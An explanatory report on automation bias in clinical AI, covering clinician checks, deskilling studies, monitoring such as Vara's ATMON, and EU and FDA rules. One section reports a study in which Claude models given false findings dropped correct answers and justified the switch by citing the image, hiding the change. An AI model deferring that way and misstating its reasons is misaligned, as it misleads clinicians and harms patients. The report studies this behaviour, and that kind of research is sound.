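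Clinicians often don't file a report even when they notice a problem. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, found that respondents preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors rather than use formal channels. It cites an analysis of 12 years of incident reports from England and Wales, in which only about two in a million concerned failures of health IT. For medication errors, *Beyond Human Error* cites a review in which direct observers found 0.95 errors per patient per day, while voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02. None of these findings are specific to software that reads images or ECGs, but a missed tumour is harder for a bystander to notice than a wrong dose, so there is little reason to expect better reporting.

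ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, nearly a third had seen AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. The survey covered every kind of clinical AI and counted only errors that someone had recognised. ECRI has since expanded its reporting network to include AI errors and near misses.

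Some faults would go undetected even if every individual case were reported perfectly. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that does not show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a hospital can discover this only by analysing the whole group.

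## Ways to keep the clinician's check effective

To catch a wrong reading, a clinician needs to form an opinion independently of the software. Most measures meant to protect that independence change when or how the software shows its advice. Few have been well tested on clinicians, and some use up the time hospitals hoped the software would save.

### Reading before seeing the advice

The most direct measure is to have the clinician record a reading before seeing the software's. This keeps the clinician from anchoring on the software's answer or ending the search early because the software marked nothing on the image.

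*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool's findings from the start with showing them only after the radiologists had entered a provisional decision. Those who decided first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. It took no extra time, which surprised the researchers.

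That may not hold for very quick readings. Radiologists in the PRAIM screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", so taking five seconds to enter a first decision would make a typical reading nearly a third longer. Readers may also search less carefully if they expect help from the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected such help.

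*If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a more demanding version, in which the doctor first assesses a photograph of the back of the eye. A doctor who finds disease must write down the reasons before learning whether the software agrees. If the doctor finds nothing but the software does, the software marks the area and prompts the doctor to consider the opposite conclusion. The study collected ophthalmologists' opinions of the design but did not measure accuracy. Because only a positive finding requires written reasons, the design could discourage a busy doctor from reporting a doubtful one.

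### Speaking up only on disagreement

With a safety net like PRAIM's, readers spend extra time only on disputed cases, and they don't see a message of agreement that they might count as independent evidence. But a radiologist who calls a mammogram normal and gets no alert still learns that the software did not find it highly suspicious, and may come to depend on the alert. PRAIM did not compare its safety net with other ways of showing the same advice, so it can't show that this timing works best.

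A two-sided version would also alert readers when they have found something and the software has not. This could prevent some false alarms, but it could also lead readers to dismiss real cancers.

### Offering several diagnoses or none

A list of candidate diagnoses is meant to stop the clinician from settling on the first one. It helped in the Czech ECG experiment, but the list there always included the right answer. A list that omits the right answer could mislead just as a single wrong suggestion does, and the diagnoses on a longer list take longer to rule out.

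Software can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. The MIT experiment supports this indirectly, because radiologists did worse when the program's predicted probability was in the middle of the range. Suppose a program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and gives no advice on the 200 with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of its errors. Clinicians then see 40 wrong suggestions among 800, or 5% instead of 10%. But those 40 are the errors made with the highest confidence, and clinicians who have learned that the program gives advice only when its confidence is high may be less likely to question them.

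### Boxes, heatmaps and written reasons

An explanation, such as a box around a suspicious area, should make advice easier to check by showing the radiologist where to look. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Five radiologists read each X-ray four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong.

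| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice clearly did harm in every condition. Boxes appeared to reduce the number of missed cancers, which is odd because those cancers were on X-rays without a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the unmarked ones. A simpler explanation is practice, since the session with boxes always came last and the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The difference is also small. Five radiologists each read four such X-rays, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is only two or three missed cancers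 in 20 readings.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. A radiologist may take a heatmap as a sign that the software has detected something in the coloured area, and written reasons may be even more persuasive. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, give an example from an AI agent, a program that can call on other software. The agent first correctly described a patient's diaphragm as having its normal curve. After the researchers gave it a false finding, it reported "hyperexpanded lungs with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". A doctor who read only the second description would have little reason to doubt it, because it is specific and confidently worded. The researchers did not test this on doctors, so the size of the danger is unknown.

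### Training, warnings and records

Hospitals could train clinicians on cases that their own software has misread. Clinicians would learn which abnormalities the software tends to miss, and so where to search most carefully themselves. The training takes staff away from their work but adds no time to each reading. The hospital would have to repeat it after updates that change the software's mistakes. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite behavioural research suggesting that psychological nudges may help people use AI more critically, but that research does not show that such a course works in a hospital.

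Ordinary clinical training seems to help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Some of the estimates were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The junior residents often followed the wrong estimates, even though they had less confidence in them than in the right ones.

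Wrong advice barely affected the senior residents, whereas in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues even very experienced radiologists did much worse with it. The results probably differ because Atman and colleagues described the findings in words, so the residents only had to notice that the number did not fit the description, without finding or recognising anything on an image.

Clinicians may also behave differently if they know the record will show when they disagreed with the software. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists raised false alarms on 86.0% of the X-rays that the AI had wrongly flagged when they believed the patient's file would include the AI result, and on 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete it. The researchers suspect that agreeing feels safer when the AI result is on file. The difference was statistically significant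 but amounts to about two readings in 40, and nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit or complaint.

This is awkward for hospitals, which need a record of disagreements to audit the clinician's check. They could keep the audit log outside the patient's file, or make clear that reviewers also examine cases where the clinician agreed with a wrong result. Bernstein and colleagues did not test either approach.

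### Counting helpful and harmful switches

A hospital can find out whether its clinicians' checks work by logging the clinician's first decision, the software's advice and the clinician's final decision for each case. It should also log the software version, and add the true diagnosis later from biopsies, scans or follow-up. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, recommends similar documentation and audit for sonographers.

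Suppose a hospital has this information for 1,000 cases with a yes-or-no decision.

| First decision | Software's advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 780 | 780 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The clinicians were right in 850 cases at first and in 901 at the end. They made 72 helpful switches, from wrong to right, and 21 harmful ones, from right to wrong. To judge the check itself, the hospital should divide each number by the cases in which that switch could have happened:

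harmful switch rate = right-to-wrong switches ÷ cases with a right first decision and wrong advice = 21 ÷ 70 = 30%

helpful switch rate = wrong-to-right switches ÷ cases with a wrong first decision and right advice = 72 ÷ 120 = 60%

Researchers often divide by all cases instead, as Rosbach and colleagues did to get their rate of 7% in pathology. Here that would give 2.1%. If an update halved the number of wrong suggestions, this figure would fall to about 1% even if clinicians were as easily misled as before. The 30% would stay the same, so it better measures how well the clinicians' check works.

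Clinicians sometimes change their reading of a case for reasons unrelated to the software's advice. Elnaeem describes a study in which 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions, and the variability within each physician's own readings was 13.6% without software and 10.8% with it. A hospital could estimate how often this happens by asking clinicians to take a second look, without advice, at a random sample of cases. It should also count missed disease and false alarms separately.

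For a percentage or a score, the log can show how far the clinician moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (software's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the software estimates 40% and the pathologist then settles on 15%, the weight is −0.25 because the pathologist moved away from the advice. The version that Rosbach and colleagues used counts only distances, so it would give 0.17 and make the pathologist look slightly persuaded.

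### Losing the skill to read unaided

None of these measures will help much if the clinician's own first reading gets worse. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for patients' age and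 sex hardly changed the result.

The software may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested the heavier workload as another possible explanation. The researchers also didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred or how long the endoscopists spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

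Another clue is that even with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% originally, though that difference could be due to chance. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else had reduced detection. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software if using it makes the doctors in the comparison group worse.

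In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be a sensible shift of attention, since endoscopists who trust the software to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining. They say this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice without the software and separate audits of aided and unaided performance. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

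Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
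|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced group's results are harder to interpret. These doctors were gaining experience over about two years, which could hide a loss of skill, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after removing the software, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is closer to that of a radiologist who uses software all day and has to notice when it is wrong. The results would also be consistent if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure excludes.

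A three-year study in Yokohama, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had colonoscopies without the software. It also found no decline in detection in that half. The study was not randomised, and patients examined without the software had more invasive cancers. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups and accepts that only larger, longer studies can settle the matter.

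There is much less evidence for X-rays, mammograms and ECGs. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in medicine in only one study, the Polish one. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 19 people, nearly all cancer-care professionals. Some described over-reliance and less critical review of AI results, but interviews can't show whether anyone's unaided reading had worsened.

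### Using a second AI as the checker

A hospital could have a second program check the first one's reading. This would take little staff time, but programs trained on similar images may miss the same disease. The second program also has to stick to a correct answer when it is shown a wrong one from the first.

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, though a few of the strongest model's runs failed. The researchers then introduced a false finding and asked again. The finding appeared either in the output of an image-analysis tool the model could choose to call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

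| Model | Right first answers | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, so although it looks like a good checker of other software, it seems to have resisted bad advice largely by ignoring the tool. Sonnet 5's result also looks better than it should, because in seven of the 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw the false finding. It gave up the right answer in three of the other eight.

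The models almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with what they had seen. When they switched to a wrong answer, they usually cited the image as the reason, so a clinician could not detect the switch from the final explanation. Three models made fewer errors when instructed to check the tool's findings against the image, but the sample was too small to establish that the instruction helped.

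These percentages are very rough. The researchers had planned to use 251 cases, and all the models came from one company. The tool and the radiologist also differed in how their findings reached the models. The tool returned structured data on request, while the radiologist's opinion arrived unprompted in ordinary prose, so the models may have deferred to the supposed expert or simply to whatever the user told them.

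The results suggest that a checking program should receive only the image and record its answer before it is given anyone else's. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either is shown the other's, but presents this as an untested idea. A person still has to settle any disagreement between the two programs, and that person can also be misled.

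### Where checking conflicts with saving time

Requiring radiologists to read the image before seeing the AI's output conflicts most directly with drafted reports. At Northwestern's hospitals, drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray, and writing down a conclusion before opening the draft could easily take that long. Reading first also conflicts with showing a "normal" tag before the radiologist opens the image, since much of the hoped-for saving comes from reading tagged images faster. For lung nodules on chest CT, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several studies in which showing the AI's marks from the start was quicker than showing them after an unaided reading, with only slightly poorer performance. However, those studies often tested a single task, and radiologists normally have to check the rest of the scan too.

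Replacing the second reader in breast screening with software creates much less conflict, because the remaining reader can work without seeing the software's output. Alerts that appear only when the reader and the software disagree take little time overall, as long as they are rare. If 1.5% of mammograms trigger one and each takes 99 seconds, as in PRAIM, the average is about 1.5 seconds per mammogram.

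The more often clinicians practise without the software, the less time it saves. If it cuts reading time by 30%, switching it off one day in ten reduces the average saving to 27%. Patients seen on those days also lose whatever benefit the software brings. Practising on old cases avoids this loss to patients, but the hospital has to find time for it outside normal reading.

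## Monitoring, legal duties and reports issued without a clinician

A hospital tests reading software with its current equipment, patients and software version. Any of these can change later, so someone has to keep monitoring the software's performance. In Europe this duty falls first on the manufacturer, which must monitor its product for as long as hospitals use it. Eisemann and colleagues report that Vara monitored the software's predictions live during the PRAIM screening study to meet these rules. The company also updated the product ten times during the study's 20 months, usually without changing the AI models.

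The hospital also has to monitor the software, because it is the first to know when a new mammography machine arrives and it holds the biopsy results. Many of the NHS trusts that introduced chest X-ray software were poorly equipped to do this.

### What to measure

| Measure | What a change may mean | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases flagged or tagged "normal" | New equipment, patients or software version | Accuracy can fall while the share stays the same |
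| Recall rate | More false alarms, or readers who accept more of them | Readers may be dismissing a growing number of bad flags |
| Cancer detection rate | More missed disease | Cancers are few, so chance moves the rate a lot |
| Override rate | Better or worse advice | Readers may have become more or less careful |
| Equipment and software versions | A likely cause for a sudden jump | A change of version may do no harm |

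Some of these measures show a problem much sooner than others. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, roughly as many as a typical PRAIM site, and its software tags 60% of them "normal". The monthly figure will usually vary by chance between about 58% and 62%. If a new machine pushes it to 65%, the site can see the change within a month.

A fall in cancer detection takes much longer to notice. At 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, the site finds about 13 a month, and chance can easily make that 7 or 20. The typical random variation in a count is about its square root, and a fall stands out once it is around twice that size. For a fall of one-fifth, the number of cancers the site should have found by then, *N*, is:

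0.2 × *N* = 2 × √*N*, so *N* = 100

That takes seven or eight months at one site. Twenty sites with the same fault would need less than two weeks if their results were pooled. This is a good reason to let the manufacturer do the monitoring, since it can pool results that no single hospital has, although it would then be judging its own product. None of these measures directly counts the cancers that both the software and the readers miss.

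Someone also has to decide how large a change should trigger action. If a site checks one measure every working day and acts on any result that chance alone would produce one day in 20, it will have about one false alarm a month. Wider limits reduce false alarms but let a real fault continue for longer.

### Vara's monitoring system

The most ambitious system described so far is Vara's ATMON. In a press release, Vara (2026) says that ATMON sets each site's threshold, then tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals. A longer post by Vara also lists cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these signals moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since its first in Germany in 2019.

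The company is the only source for these claims. Neither announcement gives the limits, how quickly ATMON reacts or how often it has returned a site to full reading. The system would probably catch a sudden change in the share of examinations tagged "normal", but it is much less clear whether it would catch a gradual rise in missed cancers. A published record of its alarms and failures would help settle that.

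Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If the software normally reports 56.7% of examinations alone, radiologists read the other 43.3%, and a return to full reading immediately multiplies their screen reading by 2.3. A service that had come to rely on fewer readers would quickly build up a backlog. Radiologists might cope for a few days by postponing other tasks, because screen reading is a small part of most breast radiologists' work (9% in the Norwegian survey), but a fault that took months to fix would be a serious problem.

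Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month and serves over half of Germany's screening programme. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the company's documents give inconsistent versions of these figures, with one putting the monthly total at 150,000. Even at the lower total, a fault in a shared model could affect many women before anyone noticed it.

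### European certification

Reading software needs a CE mark under the Medical Devices Regulation before a company can sell it in the European Union. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body examines the evidence first. Vara's product is in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which notified body assessed it.

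The certificate lets Vara offer the product but does not oblige any screening programme to use it. In Germany, Vara's home market, the screening programme follows a binding national guideline and two radiologists read every examination. Germany would have to change its rules before radiologists could stop reading some of them. Vara doesn't expect programmes to switch immediately.

Some older devices are still on sale under earlier, less strict rules. The European Commission says the EU extended their transition period because notified bodies had limited capacity and many manufacturers were not ready. The extension ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the device's risk class.

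### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices like Vara's. The European Commission's *Article 14* is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. It requires companies to supply a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

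Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on AI developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The experiments on readers support the first criticism. Radiologists who thought less of advice labelled as AI were misled by it just as often, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to protect patients. The concern about enforcement is also persuasive, because even researchers struggle to show that automation bias caused a particular error when they don't know what the clinician would have decided alone.

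Hospitals have their own duties as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, a clause reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Authority and support matter because a junior doctor alone at night may think a printed ECG diagnosis is wrong but not feel able to overrule it.

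None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the hospital's duties start on the same day. The rules were due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The same regulation softened a duty to train staff, so organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is good enough.

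The Commission could narrow manufacturers' duty to design for human oversight before that duty takes effect. A new paragraph in the Act, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles include the manufacturer's duty (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to provide oversight (Article 26). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

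The EU is also revising its device law. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying it (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

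The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks. Manufacturers have the opposite interest. Their association, MedTech Europe, regrets that devices remain under two sets of AI rules and sees the device reform as the way to change this.

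### How the FDA treats image and ECG software

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation if the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Software that analyses medical images or ECG signals does not qualify for this exemption, so the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

Most such products reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. MedCognetics, for example, obtained clearance this way for software that moves suspicious mammograms up the reading queue. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports the same kind of clearance for chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Equivalence to an earlier product does not in itself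 show that clinicians make better decisions with the new one.

Products with no equivalent can use the De Novo route, as Queen of Hearts did for ECGs. Software that drafts whole reports may need it too. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports. This status gives a company more contact with the FDA and faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

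A company needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Lunit obtained one for version 1.2 of its software for 3D mammograms, which added comparison with earlier images. Since 2022, US law has let a company submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without new clearance.

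These plans let companies correct faults sooner, but a hospital may receive an altered program without a new FDA decision to alert it. The hospital still has to test its own threshold because scores can jump after an update, as the tuberculosis program's did. FDA clearance doesn't always set that threshold. AuntMinnie's *Lunit gets FDA nod for next-gen 3D mammography AI algorithm* (2026) reports that Lunit's new version offers a choice of three thresholds, so two hospitals with the same cleared product can miss different numbers of cancers.

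### Liability for following or overriding the software

When a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, the court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. The same test applies when the doctor used software, but the software can add evidence, such as a stored flag showing that the hospital had a warning about the tumour and that the radiologist dismissed it.

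Jurors may judge such a dismissal harshly. Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the experiment on wrong chest X-ray advice, later tested this with mock jurors in the United States. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. Mock jurors read a short summary and hear no expert witnesses, so the result is better evidence of public attitudes than of court decisions.

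Radiologists who expect this reaction have a reason to recall patients whose flags they would otherwise dismiss. In the arbitration study of Google's mammography software, readers dismissed the flags of 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it. Any of those 93 flags could become evidence in a lawsuit, while nobody sues over the 2,307 correct dismissals. A hospital that wants its radiologists to use their own judgement therefore needs to support them when they reasonably dismiss a flag, even if the patient turns out to have cancer.

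Following wrong advice from software is not a reliable defence for a doctor. Manufacturers of decision support commonly state that the clinician remains responsible for the final decision, as Powerful Medical does for its ECG software. A doctor who copies an obviously wrong ECG diagnosis can hardly use the software's error as an excuse. Responsibility is harder to judge when the software reports a weak heart muscle, because the doctor can't check that on the ECG. A court could then fairly expect the doctor to make a sensible decision about whether to order an ultrasound.

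Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to claim against manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one. The patient will still have to show that a defect was at least likely, which is hard because even software that works as intended is expected to miss some disease.

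### Earlier software that reports alone

Vara's product is the first to report mammograms without a radiologist, but other specialties began using AI without a clinician's reading earlier. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The Next Web describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the program issues a result that no clinician has interpreted. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

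Many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations, so some of IDx-DR's patients would otherwise have had no examination, and a miss by IDx-DR may leave them no worse off. In a European breast screening programme, however, two radiologists would otherwise have read each woman's mammogram, and one of them might have found a cancer that Vara's software misses.

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a European Class IIb certificate in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that it finds free of abnormalities. This is harder than ruling out cancer on a mammogram because a chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases. The NHS silent trial tested a different program, which missed a significant abnormality in about one in 400 of the X-rays it classified as normal.

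AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reports that Vara already had a certificate for its software as an independent second reader. The new certificate covers only organised screening, so the software cannot clear a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump. At least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara's announcements don't give the share of examinations it expects the software to clear. The product register Grand Challenge lists no FDA clearance for Vara.

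### PRAIM's simulation of unread mammograms

PRAIM is the main published evidence for Vara's autonomous product, although radiologists read every examination in the study. After the study ended, Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged "normal". They did not count any recall or cancer diagnosis that followed from reading those examinations.

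| Change compared with screening without AI | Everything read | "Normal" examinations unread |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers detected | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | +1.4% | −19.4% |
| Women recalled | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Women biopsied | +8.2% | +5.8% |

The 16.7% increase in cancers found comes from using the software on the mammograms that are still read, not from leaving the others unread. Comparing the two columns shows that removing the radiologists results in slightly fewer cancers detected and far fewer recalls.

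Radiologists using the software recalled 1,905 women whose examinations it had tagged "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving these examinations unread would have spared about 94 healthy women a recall for every cancer missed. In a programme that screens a million women a year, 567,000 examinations would go unread. Radiologists reading them would have found 73 cancers at the rate in PRAIM's AI group, or 132 at the rate in the control group, where readers had not seen the tag.

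The simulation can't show how radiologists would read the remaining examinations. About 16 in every 1,000 women in this group had cancer, compared with 6 in 1,000 overall, and readers who see cancer more often may recall more women. The simulation also kept two readers for every remaining examination, whereas Vara's certificate requires only one. PRAIM neither tested nor simulated a programme that leaves some examinations unread by radiologists and uses a single reader for the rest. The 16.7% figure would also be too favourable if the tag had made radiologists less careful.

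### Should a radiologist still read the normal ones?

Supporters of autonomous reporting can argue that radiologists already check these mammograms only slightly. In PRAIM, half of the examinations tagged "normal" took 16 seconds or less, though the average was 39 seconds because some took much longer. At that average, two readers would spend about 170 hours on tagged examinations per cancer found. On the other examinations, they would spend less than two and a half hours per cancer. A screening service short of radiologists could find more disease by assigning its radiologists to almost any other task.

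A programme could strengthen a weak check by hiding the "normal" tag, which might make radiologists look harder, but they would lose the time the tag saves. It could also keep one of the two readers, as the MASAI trial did for all but its highest-scoring examinations. If PRAIM's sites had used one reader for the tagged examinations and two for the rest, they would have saved 28% of their readings instead of 57%, and a radiologist would still have seen every woman's images.

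A radiologist may also notice things that the software does not look for, such as swollen lymph nodes, a ruptured implant or an image so badly positioned that it needs repeating. PRAIM counted cancers, so its results don't show how many of these other problems would be missed if no radiologist read the images. The number is probably small in screening mammography, where readers spend little time on each case and look mainly for cancer, and where other software can check image quality. It could be far greater for chest X-rays or CT scans, which show many more organs.

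Drift is a more serious objection. Once nobody reads the cleared examinations, the service no longer hears from radiologists who disagree with the software. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 tagged examinations to consensus meetings, and a sudden rise in that number would have been an early warning of drift. Vara's answer is ATMON. A service could also have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but a single site would learn very little about missed cancers this way. If it screened 2,000 women a month and sampled 5% of the cleared examinations, radiologists would read about 680 extra examinations a year and find one missed cancer roughly every six years. A national programme screening a million women a year would find about six or seven a year with the same 5% sample.

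The most complete check is to count interval cancers, but by the time they are counted, the software may have cleared mammograms for two years. Testing the software on stored mammograms from women known to have cancer is quicker, and a service could do it after every update. This test works less well when the mammography machine has changed, because the stored images come from the old one.

The other difficulty is deciding who is responsible for errors. A clinician signs the report when software only supports the decision. If the software reports alone, a woman whose cancer it missed might have a claim against the manufacturer, the screening service that chose the product or whoever set the threshold. Supporters can argue that this is fairer than blaming a radiologist for a 16-second glance. Responsibility could also be clearer if the manufacturer accepts liability for reports its software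 issues alone, as the maker of IDx-DR has done. Vara's announcements do not mention liability. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that guidelines should define when software can replace double reading and that any evaluation should cover the legal implications.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the AI Act will require. This is a defensible reading of Article 14, which requires people to monitor how a system operates and does not mention a second look at every case. But this approach moves the risk of over-reliance from the radiologist reading a mammogram to the people watching the monitoring system, who may also assume that nothing is wrong when the system raises no alarm.
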